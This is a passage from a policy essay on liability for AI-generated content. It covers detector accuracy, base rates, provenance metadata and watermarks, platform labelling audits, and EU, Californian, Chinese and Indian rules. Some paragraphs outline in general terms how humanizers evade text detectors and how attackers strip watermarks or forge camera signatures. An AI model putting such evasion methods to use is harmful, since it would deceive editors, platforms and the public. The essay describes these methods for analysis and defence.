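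In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli proposes a "good faith provision" for companies that deploy AI. Companies would have to assess risks, install safeguards, set up oversight, review how their systems perform, and document all of this. Despite the provision's name, these requirements are much closer to reasonable care than to honesty alone. A startup that made a sincere effort to follow them would have some protection from liability for unintended harm.

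Cistulli would make duties depend on a company's capacity as well as on the risk, mainly because lawsuits are expensive for startups. She cites estimates of $15,000 to $80,000 for asking a court to dismiss a case, and $100,000 to more than $500,000 for taking one from discovery through trial. These costs are a weakness of conditional immunity. Section 230 often ends a case early, but a court usually needs evidence to decide whether a company's steps were reasonable, so a company that acted reasonably could still spend half a million dollars proving it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by listing measures that would be enough in common situations.

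A lower standard of care for small companies is harder to defend, because a false accusation can hurt just as much when it comes from a startup. Hand's formula already takes some account of size. A filter that costs $100,000 a year adds a hundredth of a cent per answer for a company that produces a billion answers a year, but ten cents per answer for one that produces a million. A small company may therefore have good reason not to buy the filter, but that reason doesn't excuse it from a check that costs every company the same per item.

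### Can anyone put a price on a reputation?

Critics object that L has no market price when the harm is a damaged reputation or the humiliation of appearing in a fake intimate video. A company could easily choose a low figure for L and conclude that it need not check.

Courts already put figures on such losses when they award damages, and a rough estimate is often enough for the formula. In the ad network's example, if 1% of items are harmful, the check is worthwhile when each harmful item causes more than about $186 of loss. If 0.1% are harmful, the threshold is about $1,874. A false accusation of rape clearly causes the victim a loss greater than either figure, even if the exact amount is unknown.

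This reply is less convincing for fake intimate images. Even if a price could be found, many people would deny that enough convenience for other users could justify leaving one woman unprotected. Fixed duties, such as the 48-hour removal deadline in the Take It Down Act, are more appropriate there. The formula can still help decide how much a platform should do beyond that minimum.

### Who has the numbers, and who can predict the result?

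The intermediary usually knows how often its check fails and what it costs, but the injured person doesn't. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms disclose only limited information about how they label AI content and what the results are. A company could exaggerate the cost of checking, or avoid measuring a problem so that nobody could prove the company knew how common it was.

Courts could make the company produce its figures and, if it kept none, presume that the check was worthwhile. Companies would then be safer keeping records than avoiding them. The EU's draft AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, included a related idea. Feng explains that it would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output.

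A flexible test is hard to predict, even with good figures. Hand ruled that a barge in a busy wartime harbour needed someone aboard in daylight, but he expressly left open what it needed at night. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, warns that "Uncertain liability creates paralysis", although he is arguing for more regulation of AI. A weekly newspaper cannot be expected to estimate false positive rates before each edition.

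A company does not have to weigh cost against risk for itself if a court, regulator or trade body has already done so for a common situation and turned the answer into a rule, such as comparing every AI-supplied quotation with its source. The European Commission has begun to do this for large platforms. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend that these platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels when users reshare the material. Such rules will go out of date as checks become cheaper and more accurate, and regulators can weigh cost against risk again to decide when to change them.

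## How reliably detectors identify AI-generated material

The cost test for imperfect checks requires two figures about a detector: the share of AI-generated items it catches and its false positive rate. In 2026, both were excellent for text written entirely by AI but poor for images from the newest generators. For video, they depended heavily on how often people had already shared the file.

### How detectors work

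Some text detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model repeatedly picks a word to which it has assigned a fairly high probability, so its text is usually more predictable than a person's. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity, which measures how surprising the word choices are, and burstiness, which measures how much that surprise varies across the text. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on many texts labelled as human or AI. Pangram's maker also looks for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and trains it on those.

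Image detectors use traces that are usually too faint to see. Many generators enlarge a smaller internal version of the picture, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that subtracts the average of the surrounding pixels from each pixel, measures the detail lost when the image is shrunk to half size and enlarged again, and compares the red, green and blue channels. It also measures the strength of patterns of different widths and directions. A neural network trained on real and generated images then uses these measurements to estimate the probability that AI made the picture.

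Video detectors can examine the noise in single frames or how frames follow one another. Some use a general-purpose model to judge whether the scene is plausible. Audio detectors look for signs of voice cloning or compare a voice with a genuine recording of the same person.

### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as AI-generated. A lower threshold catches more AI material but flags more human work. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

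A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most fakes if its threshold is poorly chosen. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial image detectors on 79 fakes and 21 real photographs, all chosen to be difficult. TruthScan had a slightly better AUROC than Reality Defender, 0.92 against 0.89, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 35% of the fakes, while Reality Defender caught 84%. TruthScan flagged none of the real photographs and Reality Defender flagged two. A customer who mainly wanted to catch fakes could probably catch many more with TruthScan by lowering the threshold. But 21 photographs are far too few to measure the false positive rate well. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of real photographs would still flag none of the 21 about one time in twenty.

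*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an organisation should first decide which error matters more to it and cap that error. Of the text detectors tested, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. A newspaper that might accuse a freelancer of cheating needs a stricter cap on false positives than a platform that only uses a detector to choose posts for staff to review.

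### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 videos to a platform and 10,000 of them (1%) are deepfakes. A detector that catches 95% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos would flag 9,500 deepfakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine videos. About 16% of its 59,000 flags would be correct.

If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, the detector makes 990 false flags and about 91% of its flags are right. Catching more deepfakes would help much less. If the detector caught all 10,000 but still flagged 5% of the genuine videos, only 17% of its flags would be right.

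In general, the share of flags that are right is

s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

where s, p and f are the share caught, the frequency and the false positive rate, as in the cost test, but for AI items instead of harmful ones. The value of p varies greatly. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They also cite an audit that detected AI use in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. The table shows how often a flag is right if the detector catches 95% of AI items.

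| Share of items that AI made | Flags that are right, 5% false positive rate | Flags that are right, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 9% | 65% | 99% |
| 24% | 86% | 99.7% |

The same detector can therefore be fairly dependable on web pages and nearly useless for finding something that occurs once in a thousand uploads. A video that passes the check can also still be a deepfake. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, the detector passes 941,000 videos, of which 500 are deepfakes. The chance that a video is a deepfake falls from 1 in 100 before the check to about 1 in 1,900 if it passes, but the platform still shows all 500.

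A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both detectors would flag 9,025 deepfakes and only 2,475 genuine videos, so about 78% of the videos flagged by both would be deepfakes. But real detectors often share mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that the errors of the commercial Pangram 4 and Pangram's open version were too closely correlated to treat the two as independent.

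### Text that AI wrote, polished or disguised

The best results for text come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The study used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections to test Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models. The general-purpose models received only the document and a written request to judge it. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

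One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker, but Epoch AI also found very few false positives when it tested the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and Originality.ai flagged 4% of them, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI had written from a simple prompt.

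A detector that wrongly flags none of 9,687 human texts could still have a false positive rate of 0.03%. A detector with that rate would produce this result about one time in twenty, and it would wrongly flag about 300 of every million human texts. The rate is harder to measure on new writing. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human, but some of those flags may be correct, because some of the journalists may have used AI.

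General-purpose models have only recently become good at identifying AI-generated prose. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that later won a prize. Desai and colleagues think asking Claude would have been reasonable a few months later.

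Detectors are much less reliable when AI has edited a person's writing, or when someone has disguised AI writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of academic articles and had an AI model rewrite them. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. They flagged between 38% and 80% of the abstracts that the model had only reworded, depending on the detector and the period. The researchers then ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors, and more than 96% escaped both detectors.

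An honest writer who asks AI to polish a draft could therefore be more likely to be flagged than a dishonest one who uses a humanizer. The researchers tested only one humanizer, and detectors have changed since. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, is better at catching humanized text. Still, someone who wants to deceive an editor can try several humanizers and submit whichever version passes the detector.

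AI-generated text is also harder to detect when it imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. This matters to publishers because an impersonator, like the person who posed as Caroline Williams at Science, can easily find the real journalist's articles to imitate.

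Accuracy also depends on language. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, an open detector based on predictability, caught only about 15% of non-English AI text in one multilingual test. Counting borderline verdicts can also raise the error rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use and low-confidence verdicts were included. A publisher that adopts a detector for its low error rate should therefore count verdicts the same way the tests did.

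### Images from new generators

Each image generator leaves somewhat different traces, and a detector has to work on images from generators that its makers may never have seen. The MNW benchmark, a test collection from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS, therefore includes a few examples from many generators. The first version, described in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025), contains 250 images from each of 43 generators. It also includes images that attackers might use to fool a detector, and real cases that journalists and human rights workers had sent to experts. Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026.

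Some detectors are almost worthless on images from new generators. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors, as released, on real images and an equal number made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. The best detector was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One called AIDE labelled nearly every image real, so it got 99.3% of the real images right but caught only 0.1% of the AI ones. *DetectZoo* (2026) had reported 98% accuracy for AIDE on images from an older diffusion model.

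Retraining greatly improves detection. After training on a small part of the new collection, AIDE reached 87% and the researchers' detector reached 88.5%. But the researchers' detector still wrongly flagged about 10% of real images, even though it had trained on examples from every generator in the test. If 1% of a platform's uploads were AI-generated, only about 8% of the images it flagged would be AI-generated.

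A detector that hasn't been retrained can be much more accurate on one generator's output than on another's. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, but only 72.1% accurate on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Scientific publishers face a similar problem with AI-made figures. *SciFigDetect* (2026) describes a detector whose accuracy fell from 98% on the generator it was trained on to 28% on another.

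Ordinary processing reduces detectors' accuracy further. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) applied up to five successive changes, such as blurring, compression and colour adjustment, to images from 42 generators and to real photographs. On the hardest processed set, the best conventional detector had an AUROC of 0.55 without retraining and 0.75 with it. Most of the loss came from false positives, so a detector may flag a genuine photograph that has passed through several apps. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) had already found that detectors were much less accurate on deepfakes that circulated in 2024 than in laboratory tests.

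Companies that keep their detectors up to date can do better. In a Microsoft report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculate that proprietary detectors are right about 95% of the time on content from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. In one of their experiments, attacks on a detector succeeded 41% of the time, and training the detector on the attack images reduced that to 2%. That protection may not last, because attackers can develop new methods.

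Small edits are especially hard to catch because most of the picture is genuine. Deshmukh and colleagues describe AI edits made on a phone to real scenes as the hardest kind of image in their collection. The picture of Thai policemen in drag may have been a similar case, since someone had added only the costumes.

### Video and audio

When platforms re-encode videos to save space, they can destroy evidence that a video is AI-generated. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) compares a real frame with one from the video generator Wan2.2. Before re-encoding, the generated frame has scattered traces in smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 rounds of simulated social-media encoding, those traces are gone and both frames contain the same compression artefacts. A detector that relied on such traces performed much worse after re-encoding.

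The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) did better, keeping an average AUROC above 0.92 after fairly strong compression. That test compressed each video once rather than 20 times, which may explain much of the difference. If so, a platform should run its detector on the earliest copy it can find, before its own systems compress the file.

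Detectors that judge the content of a scene depend less on these faint traces, but *Reality Perception Gap* found two of them least reliable on socially sensitive events, where real footage also tends to have poor quality and chaotic movement. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated sharing by re-encoding videos, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding a fake news badge. As the changes accumulated, models trained for detection increasingly classified fakes as real. A newsroom that receives dramatic footage of an explosion should therefore put little weight on a detector classifying it as real.

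Detectors also struggle with impersonations made with new tools. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) found in *The DeepSpeak Dataset* that leading deepfake detectors failed to generalise to the dataset, which includes convincing face swaps, unless they were retrained.

There is less evidence about current audio detectors. Young and colleagues call fake audio a difficult problem because languages, accents, voices, recording quality and compression all vary. The first MNW collection contained 10,000 clips from 40 voice generators and three altered copies of each clip, with random noise, background sounds or changed timing. Half the clips were shorter than about 2.6 seconds, which gives a detector little audio to analyze. Calling a politician's office is still a better way to check a suspicious recording of the politician than relying on a detector's score.

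### Can people tell?

Human inspection is not a dependable substitute for a detector. In *OpenFake*, people struggled to identify images from Imagen 3 and GPT Image 1, which newer generators have since replaced. The MNW collection labels some real cases "inconsistent" because even expert analysis was inconclusive, for example when the file was low quality or heavily compressed.

A human reviewer is much more useful when she can look beyond the file, by searching for earlier copies, asking the photographer for the original, or comparing the background with other pictures of the place. If a platform gives staff ten seconds to look at each flagged picture, it may just add their guesses to the detector's errors.

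### A limit on any text detector

Detection would become impossible if AI wrote exactly as people do. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every detector, however good its design:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart human and AI text are. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

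A detector flags one such set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. At a false positive rate of x, it catches at most x + TV, capped at 100%. The AUROC is the average share caught over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging this maximum gives the formula.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 21% of AI texts.

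The main reply is that a detector can use more text. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI passages and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, so TV is 0.2. One passage is weak evidence, but an editor could check 100 independent passages from one source and flag the source if more than 50 contain the feature. She would catch an AI source about 97% of the time and wrongly flag a human one less than 2% of the time. The formula still holds, but TV is much larger for collections of 100 passages than for single ones.

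Longer texts help for the same reason, although sentences in one article are not independent samples. Chicago Booth reports that the three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages under 50 words. Testing many samples is useful to a platform that can examine an account's whole history, or to an editor with several articles by the same freelancer. It helps little with a single short post, or with a writer who uses AI only occasionally.

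Results from current detectors suggest that ordinary AI prose is still far from this limit. The share of AI text caught minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV, so the results of Desai and colleagues imply a TV of at least about 0.97 for the texts they tested. Humanized text may be closer to human writing, but its success against two detectors does not prove this, because a better detector might find differences they missed.

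### What a score can justify

A closer look is the response to a flag that requires the least evidence. If 16% of flags are correct, staff find one deepfake for about every six flagged videos they examine, which may be well worth their time if the deepfakes are fraudulent. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking a text document at about 38 cents with Pangram and 3 cents with the model GPT-6.1 Sol, so a small newspaper can easily afford to check every article from an unknown contributor.

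A public label needs much stronger evidence because a wrong one marks a photographer's real picture as fake for everyone to see. Even if 91% of flags were right, a platform that labelled every flagged picture would get about one label in eleven wrong. A platform could reasonably use a detector to choose which pictures to investigate, then label only those for which it finds other evidence of AI generation.

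In most cases, a detector's score is also not enough to justify refusing or removing material. A magazine that bans AI-written articles could treat a flag from a good text detector as strong evidence, but it should still ask the writer for drafts, notes and an explanation. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities use similar evidence. An image detector that wrongly flags 10% of real pictures cannot justify automatic refusal unless refusing a real picture does almost no harm.

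An intermediary should be equally careful not to assume that material is genuine because a detector doesn't flag it. Young and colleagues warn that the best detectors' mistakes may do the most damage, because people trust those detectors most. They also describe how someone can mislead people even when the detector is right, by using an AI generator to make a similar picture from a real photograph, then citing the detector's correct identification of the copy as AI-generated to cast doubt on the original. They regard detectors as a last resort for material that carries no signed metadata or watermark.

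A detector's score doesn't show whether a statement is true. The Chicago Sun-Times ran an AI-generated summer reading list that included ten nonexistent books. A good text detector would probably have flagged the list, giving an editor a reason to look up the books. If the freelancer had invented the ten titles himself, the detector would probably have passed the list, even though the books still didn't exist.

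## What provenance marks and platform labels can establish

A provenance mark is more direct evidence of AI generation than a detector's result, because the tool that makes a file adds the mark on purpose, while a detector has to infer AI's involvement from the pixels or words. A platform that finds a mark can show its users an AI label. But marks are easily lost, and in 2026 platforms often failed to act on marks that were still in the file.

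### Signed metadata

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. Young and colleagues explain that under this standard, an AI image generator writes a record called a manifest for each finished picture, which can include the tool, the date and any edits. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data that changes if anyone alters the picture. The generator then signs the manifest, including the hash, with a secret key and attaches it to the file.

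Software that reads the file looks for the manifest, checks that the signer is on a trusted list, and recomputes the hash. If the new hash matches the one in the manifest, nobody has changed the picture since it was signed.

The record may still have been wrong from the start. A company that signs pictures in its own data centre can protect the signing process well, but someone who controls a laptop may be able to make its software sign a false record. Even a correct record doesn't show that a picture belongs with the story it appears in, which was the problem with Dave Fanning's photograph.

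Signed metadata is easy to lose because it is separate from the image itself. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms discard it when they process an upload. The signature makes changes to the metadata detectable but doesn't prevent people from deleting it.

### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the content. An encoder slightly changes the pixels or sound in a pattern people don't notice, and a matching decoder looks for it. The pattern usually carries at least a reference number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. A robust watermark can survive compression and other ordinary changes that would destroy metadata.

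Google's SynthID is the best-known watermark for AI-generated content. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies working with Google on transparency tools. A platform needs the right decoder to read a watermark, but anyone can write software to read C2PA manifests because the standard is open.

Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no pixels to adjust. In one simple scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key picks favoured words about 50% of the time. If the model picks them 60% of the time, a 200-word passage it writes would contain about 120 favoured words, and only about one human passage in 350 would contain at least that many. A 50-word passage from the model would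 contain about 30, but one human passage in ten would contain at least that many. Short texts therefore can't carry a reliable watermark of this kind, and paraphrasing can remove the watermark from a long text.

Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks from pictures and sound. Young and colleagues cite research in which removal was nearly perfect and barely reduced quality. They warn that a public decoder can help attackers, who can change a file slightly, test it and repeat until the decoder no longer detects the watermark.

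### Reversing the evidence

An attacker can also use marks to make a real picture look generated or a generated one look real. Young and colleagues describe several such attacks.

Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to erase an unimportant detail from a genuine photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI edited the picture. If a platform then shows only a label such as "AI", viewers may dismiss the whole photograph, although everything important in it is real. A politician could do this to an embarrassing picture in a minute or two. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit occurred and, if possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

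The opposite attack starts with an AI-generated picture. The attacker removes its marks, takes a screenshot, attaches a record that lists a camera as the source, and signs it with a certificate stolen from a real device. Good verification software will reject the signature if the theft is known and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise it may present the fake as a genuine photograph.

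A cruder attack changes the date in unsigned metadata to make an old disaster seem current. Software can avoid this mistake by ignoring unsigned metadata.

### Combining marks

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a code that a company computes from a picture's general appearance and stores in a database to find similar pictures later. Only 20 combinations justified high confidence in the record, and none depended on a fingerprint. In each of the 20, the file either had a valid manifest with a matching hash or had a watermark that led to a stored manifest with a matching hash.

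A watermark can therefore recover the provenance of a picture that has lost its metadata but is otherwise unchanged. If a platform has also compressed the picture, the hash will no longer match, leaving only the watermark. That is weaker evidence, because someone could have forged the watermark or altered the picture after it was marked.

Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. This is good advice for claims that a photograph is real, since a mistake would mean the platform had vouched for a fake. It seems too strict for AI labels on social media, where routine compression weakens watermark signals and a platform would have to ignore many correct readings. The platform could instead state the basis for the label, for example "contains a Google AI watermark".

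### What a missing mark shows

A file may have no mark because a camera made it, because its AI tool doesn't add marks, or because someone removed the mark. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform finds marks on 40 of those 100. Of the 960 unmarked pictures, 60 are AI-generated, so an unmarked picture has about a 6% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 10% before the check. If the platform had found marks on 95, the chance would be about 0.6%.

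A missing mark will therefore be more informative as marks become more common and durable, but it will still be weak evidence about a picture that somebody had a reason to disguise. The British editors who took the picture of Thai policemen in drag from Facebook could have learned almost nothing from a missing mark, because either Facebook or the person who added the costumes might have removed one.

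Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of media without provenance data as more media carries it. A witness who films an atrocity on an old phone might then struggle to convince anyone that the video is real.

### How platforms handled marked files

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how four platforms treat marks on AI-generated content. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks, and the other two, from the company Luma, had only visible watermarks. The researchers used an empty account to post the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the videos on YouTube. They checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

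The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table also shows how many of the unlabelled uploads originally had a readable mark.

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Uploads not labelled | Of these, files with a readable mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 3 | 2 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 | 5 |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 10 | 8 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 | 3 |

In 18 of the 23 failures, the platform had received a file with a mark that free tools could read. TikTok and YouTube say they use C2PA metadata, but TikTok didn't label either of OpenAI's files, and YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and xAI's Grok. All four had valid C2PA data, and Instagram and X labelled the same files.

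Differences between formats may explain some failures. Files from Kling AI had a metadata field named "AIGC" instead of a C2PA manifest, and platforms labelled only one of the seven uploads of these files. But the format can't be the whole explanation, since three of the four platforms labelled a HappyHorse video that had the same kind of field.

Platforms also labelled two of Luma's seven uploads, so they were probably using something besides machine-readable marks. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, which might account for one of the two labels.

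An earlier test in 2026 by Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator produced worse results. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Mantzarlis uploaded material from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's models to five platforms, and YouTube labelled roughly half of it, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 14%. In the September test, Instagram labelled all five of the files made with those three companies' tools, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. Although both comparisons rest on few files, Instagram has probably improved a great deal. The results give no reason to think that YouTube has.

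The researchers then downloaded their posts to see whether the original marks had survived. Most were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read. TikTok consistently added new marks to record its own labels, and YouTube did so for some posts. Someone could therefore download a correctly labelled video from one platform and post it on another without the metadata that had produced the label. Hidden watermarks such as SynthID help only if the second platform has a decoder.

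### How many deepfakes carried labels

The same audit also examined existing posts. At the end of August 2026, the researchers collected posts with fresh accounts, using 15 keywords related to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722.

Three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, using a definition of a deepfake based on the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines. Two or three of them judged each post independently, then resolved disagreements. They found 75 deepfakes, including 43 among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had a label in the platform's own format. Creators add some of these labels themselves, so the share that platforms labelled automatically may have been lower.

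The deepfakes in the sample included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians. Those with viewing figures had a median of 160,000 views. Deepfakes found through the AI-related searches were generally more likely to have labels, perhaps because people who write "AI" in a caption are also more willing to declare its use.

Labels were also easier to see on some platforms than on others. All the labels on TikTok and X appeared directly with the post, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest appeared only in the description, which a person scrolling through videos is unlikely to open.

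The researchers warn that these are not platform-wide rates. With only 43 deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to nearly a half, even if the posts were a random sample of risky material. The annotators required clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had marked as unclear or apparently genuine had AI labels. The audit also didn't cover material platforms had already removed.

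The published posts can't show why a label was missing, because the researchers saw them only after the platforms had processed them. The files might have arrived with marks that the platforms ignored, or with none. The upload test is better evidence of fault because the researchers knew what each file contained.

### Do people trust unlabelled material more?

Several user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that AI labels help people recognise AI-generated material and can help to counter misinformation. Other studies in the same review found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI-generated material that has no label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan examined this possibility in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026). Users may reasonably assume that a platform which labels some AI material has checked the rest.

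The cost of incomplete labelling depends on the size of both effects. Suppose a label reduces belief in a deepfake by a percentage points, while seeing labels elsewhere increases belief in an unlabelled deepfake by b points. If the platform labels a share q of the deepfakes, and all of them have equally many viewers, labelling reduces belief overall only if

q·a > (1−q)·b

If 33% of deepfakes are labeled, as in the audit, a label has to reduce belief about twice as much as its absence increases it for average belief in deepfakes to fall. If a label reduces belief by 20 points and its absence adds 5, the average falls by about 3 points. If its absence adds 10, the benefit disappears. Labeling a larger share of deepfakes increases the benefit because more of them carry a useful label and fewer gain credibility from lacking one.

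Labels can also make people doubt true claims. Some of the reviewed studies found that people were less likely to believe an accurate statement when it came with labelled AI material. A charity that illustrates a correct statistic with a generated picture might therefore lose credibility. The label "AI-generated image" is less likely to cause this than "AI" alone, because it doesn't suggest that AI also made up the statistic.

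Even a correct warning may not undo the harm from a deepfake. Studies such as Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) question how much labels achieve. A label is therefore a poor substitute for removing a fraudulent or defamatory deepfake.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to ensure that their outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art.

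The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The September upload test fell within this transition period, so Luma's unmarked files didn't necessarily break the law.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how providers can meet the duty. For images, audio and video that can spread online, it requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, since neither is enough alone. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one.

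Signatories must also provide a free tool for reading their marks, with a limited exception for heavy use of smaller providers' tools. News organisations and fact-checkers always have free access. If the public may see the material, the tool must generally be public too, which makes Young and colleagues' warning about attackers testing altered files more pressing. The tool must show whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique.

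The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and signing it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among the other signatories. Providers that haven't signed must still obey Article 50(2).

Neither the Article nor the code requires platforms to look for marks in users' uploads. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. It also makes detection of unmarked material optional, because the drafters didn't consider the technology mature enough. Detectors' poor results on images from new generators are consistent with that judgement.

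The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it exempts purely personal, non-professional use, which may cover many social media users. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act fills part of this gap for the largest platforms, but it doesn't prescribe how they should find deepfakes.

### California, China and India

California's law is the clearest example of a duty to check for provenance marks. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, from January 2027, large online platforms must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must keep that data where technically feasible, and tell users when it reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or recorder captured it. They don't have to detect AI material that has no such data.

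The law also requires providers of generative AI systems to add hidden disclosures to their systems' output and offer a public tool for detecting it. The disclosures must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt this is achievable. They also worry that the platform duty could extend to unsigned metadata, so that if someone changed a photograph's date, a platform would display the false date.

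China requires platforms to label material according to the strength of the evidence. Gao and colleagues described it as the only country with nationwide rules on labelling every kind of AI-generated content in public online spaces. Under Article 6 of the labelling measures, in force since September 2025, a platform must check a file's metadata for a mark and, if it finds one, tell users that the material is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares AI use, the platform must label the material as possibly AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it must label the material as suspected AI content.

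The first two steps require only reading a mark or a declaration, while the third can involve a detector. The wording suits the evidence, since a user who sees "suspected" knows that the platform could be wrong. But a photographer whose real picture gets that label may still lose customers, so she needs a quick way to challenge it.

India's duty is the most demanding. Its 2026 rules require large social media platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label material that the declaration or the check confirms as synthetic. Young and colleagues described this duty when it was a 2025 proposal. If a user falsely declares that an unmarked deepfake is real, the platform cannot detect the false declaration by checking for provenance marks. It needs a detector, which can produce false positives, or some other investigation. The duty is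 reasonable only if "verify" means making a proportionate effort, because no available technology can confirm every declaration.

### An unread mark and an unmarked fake

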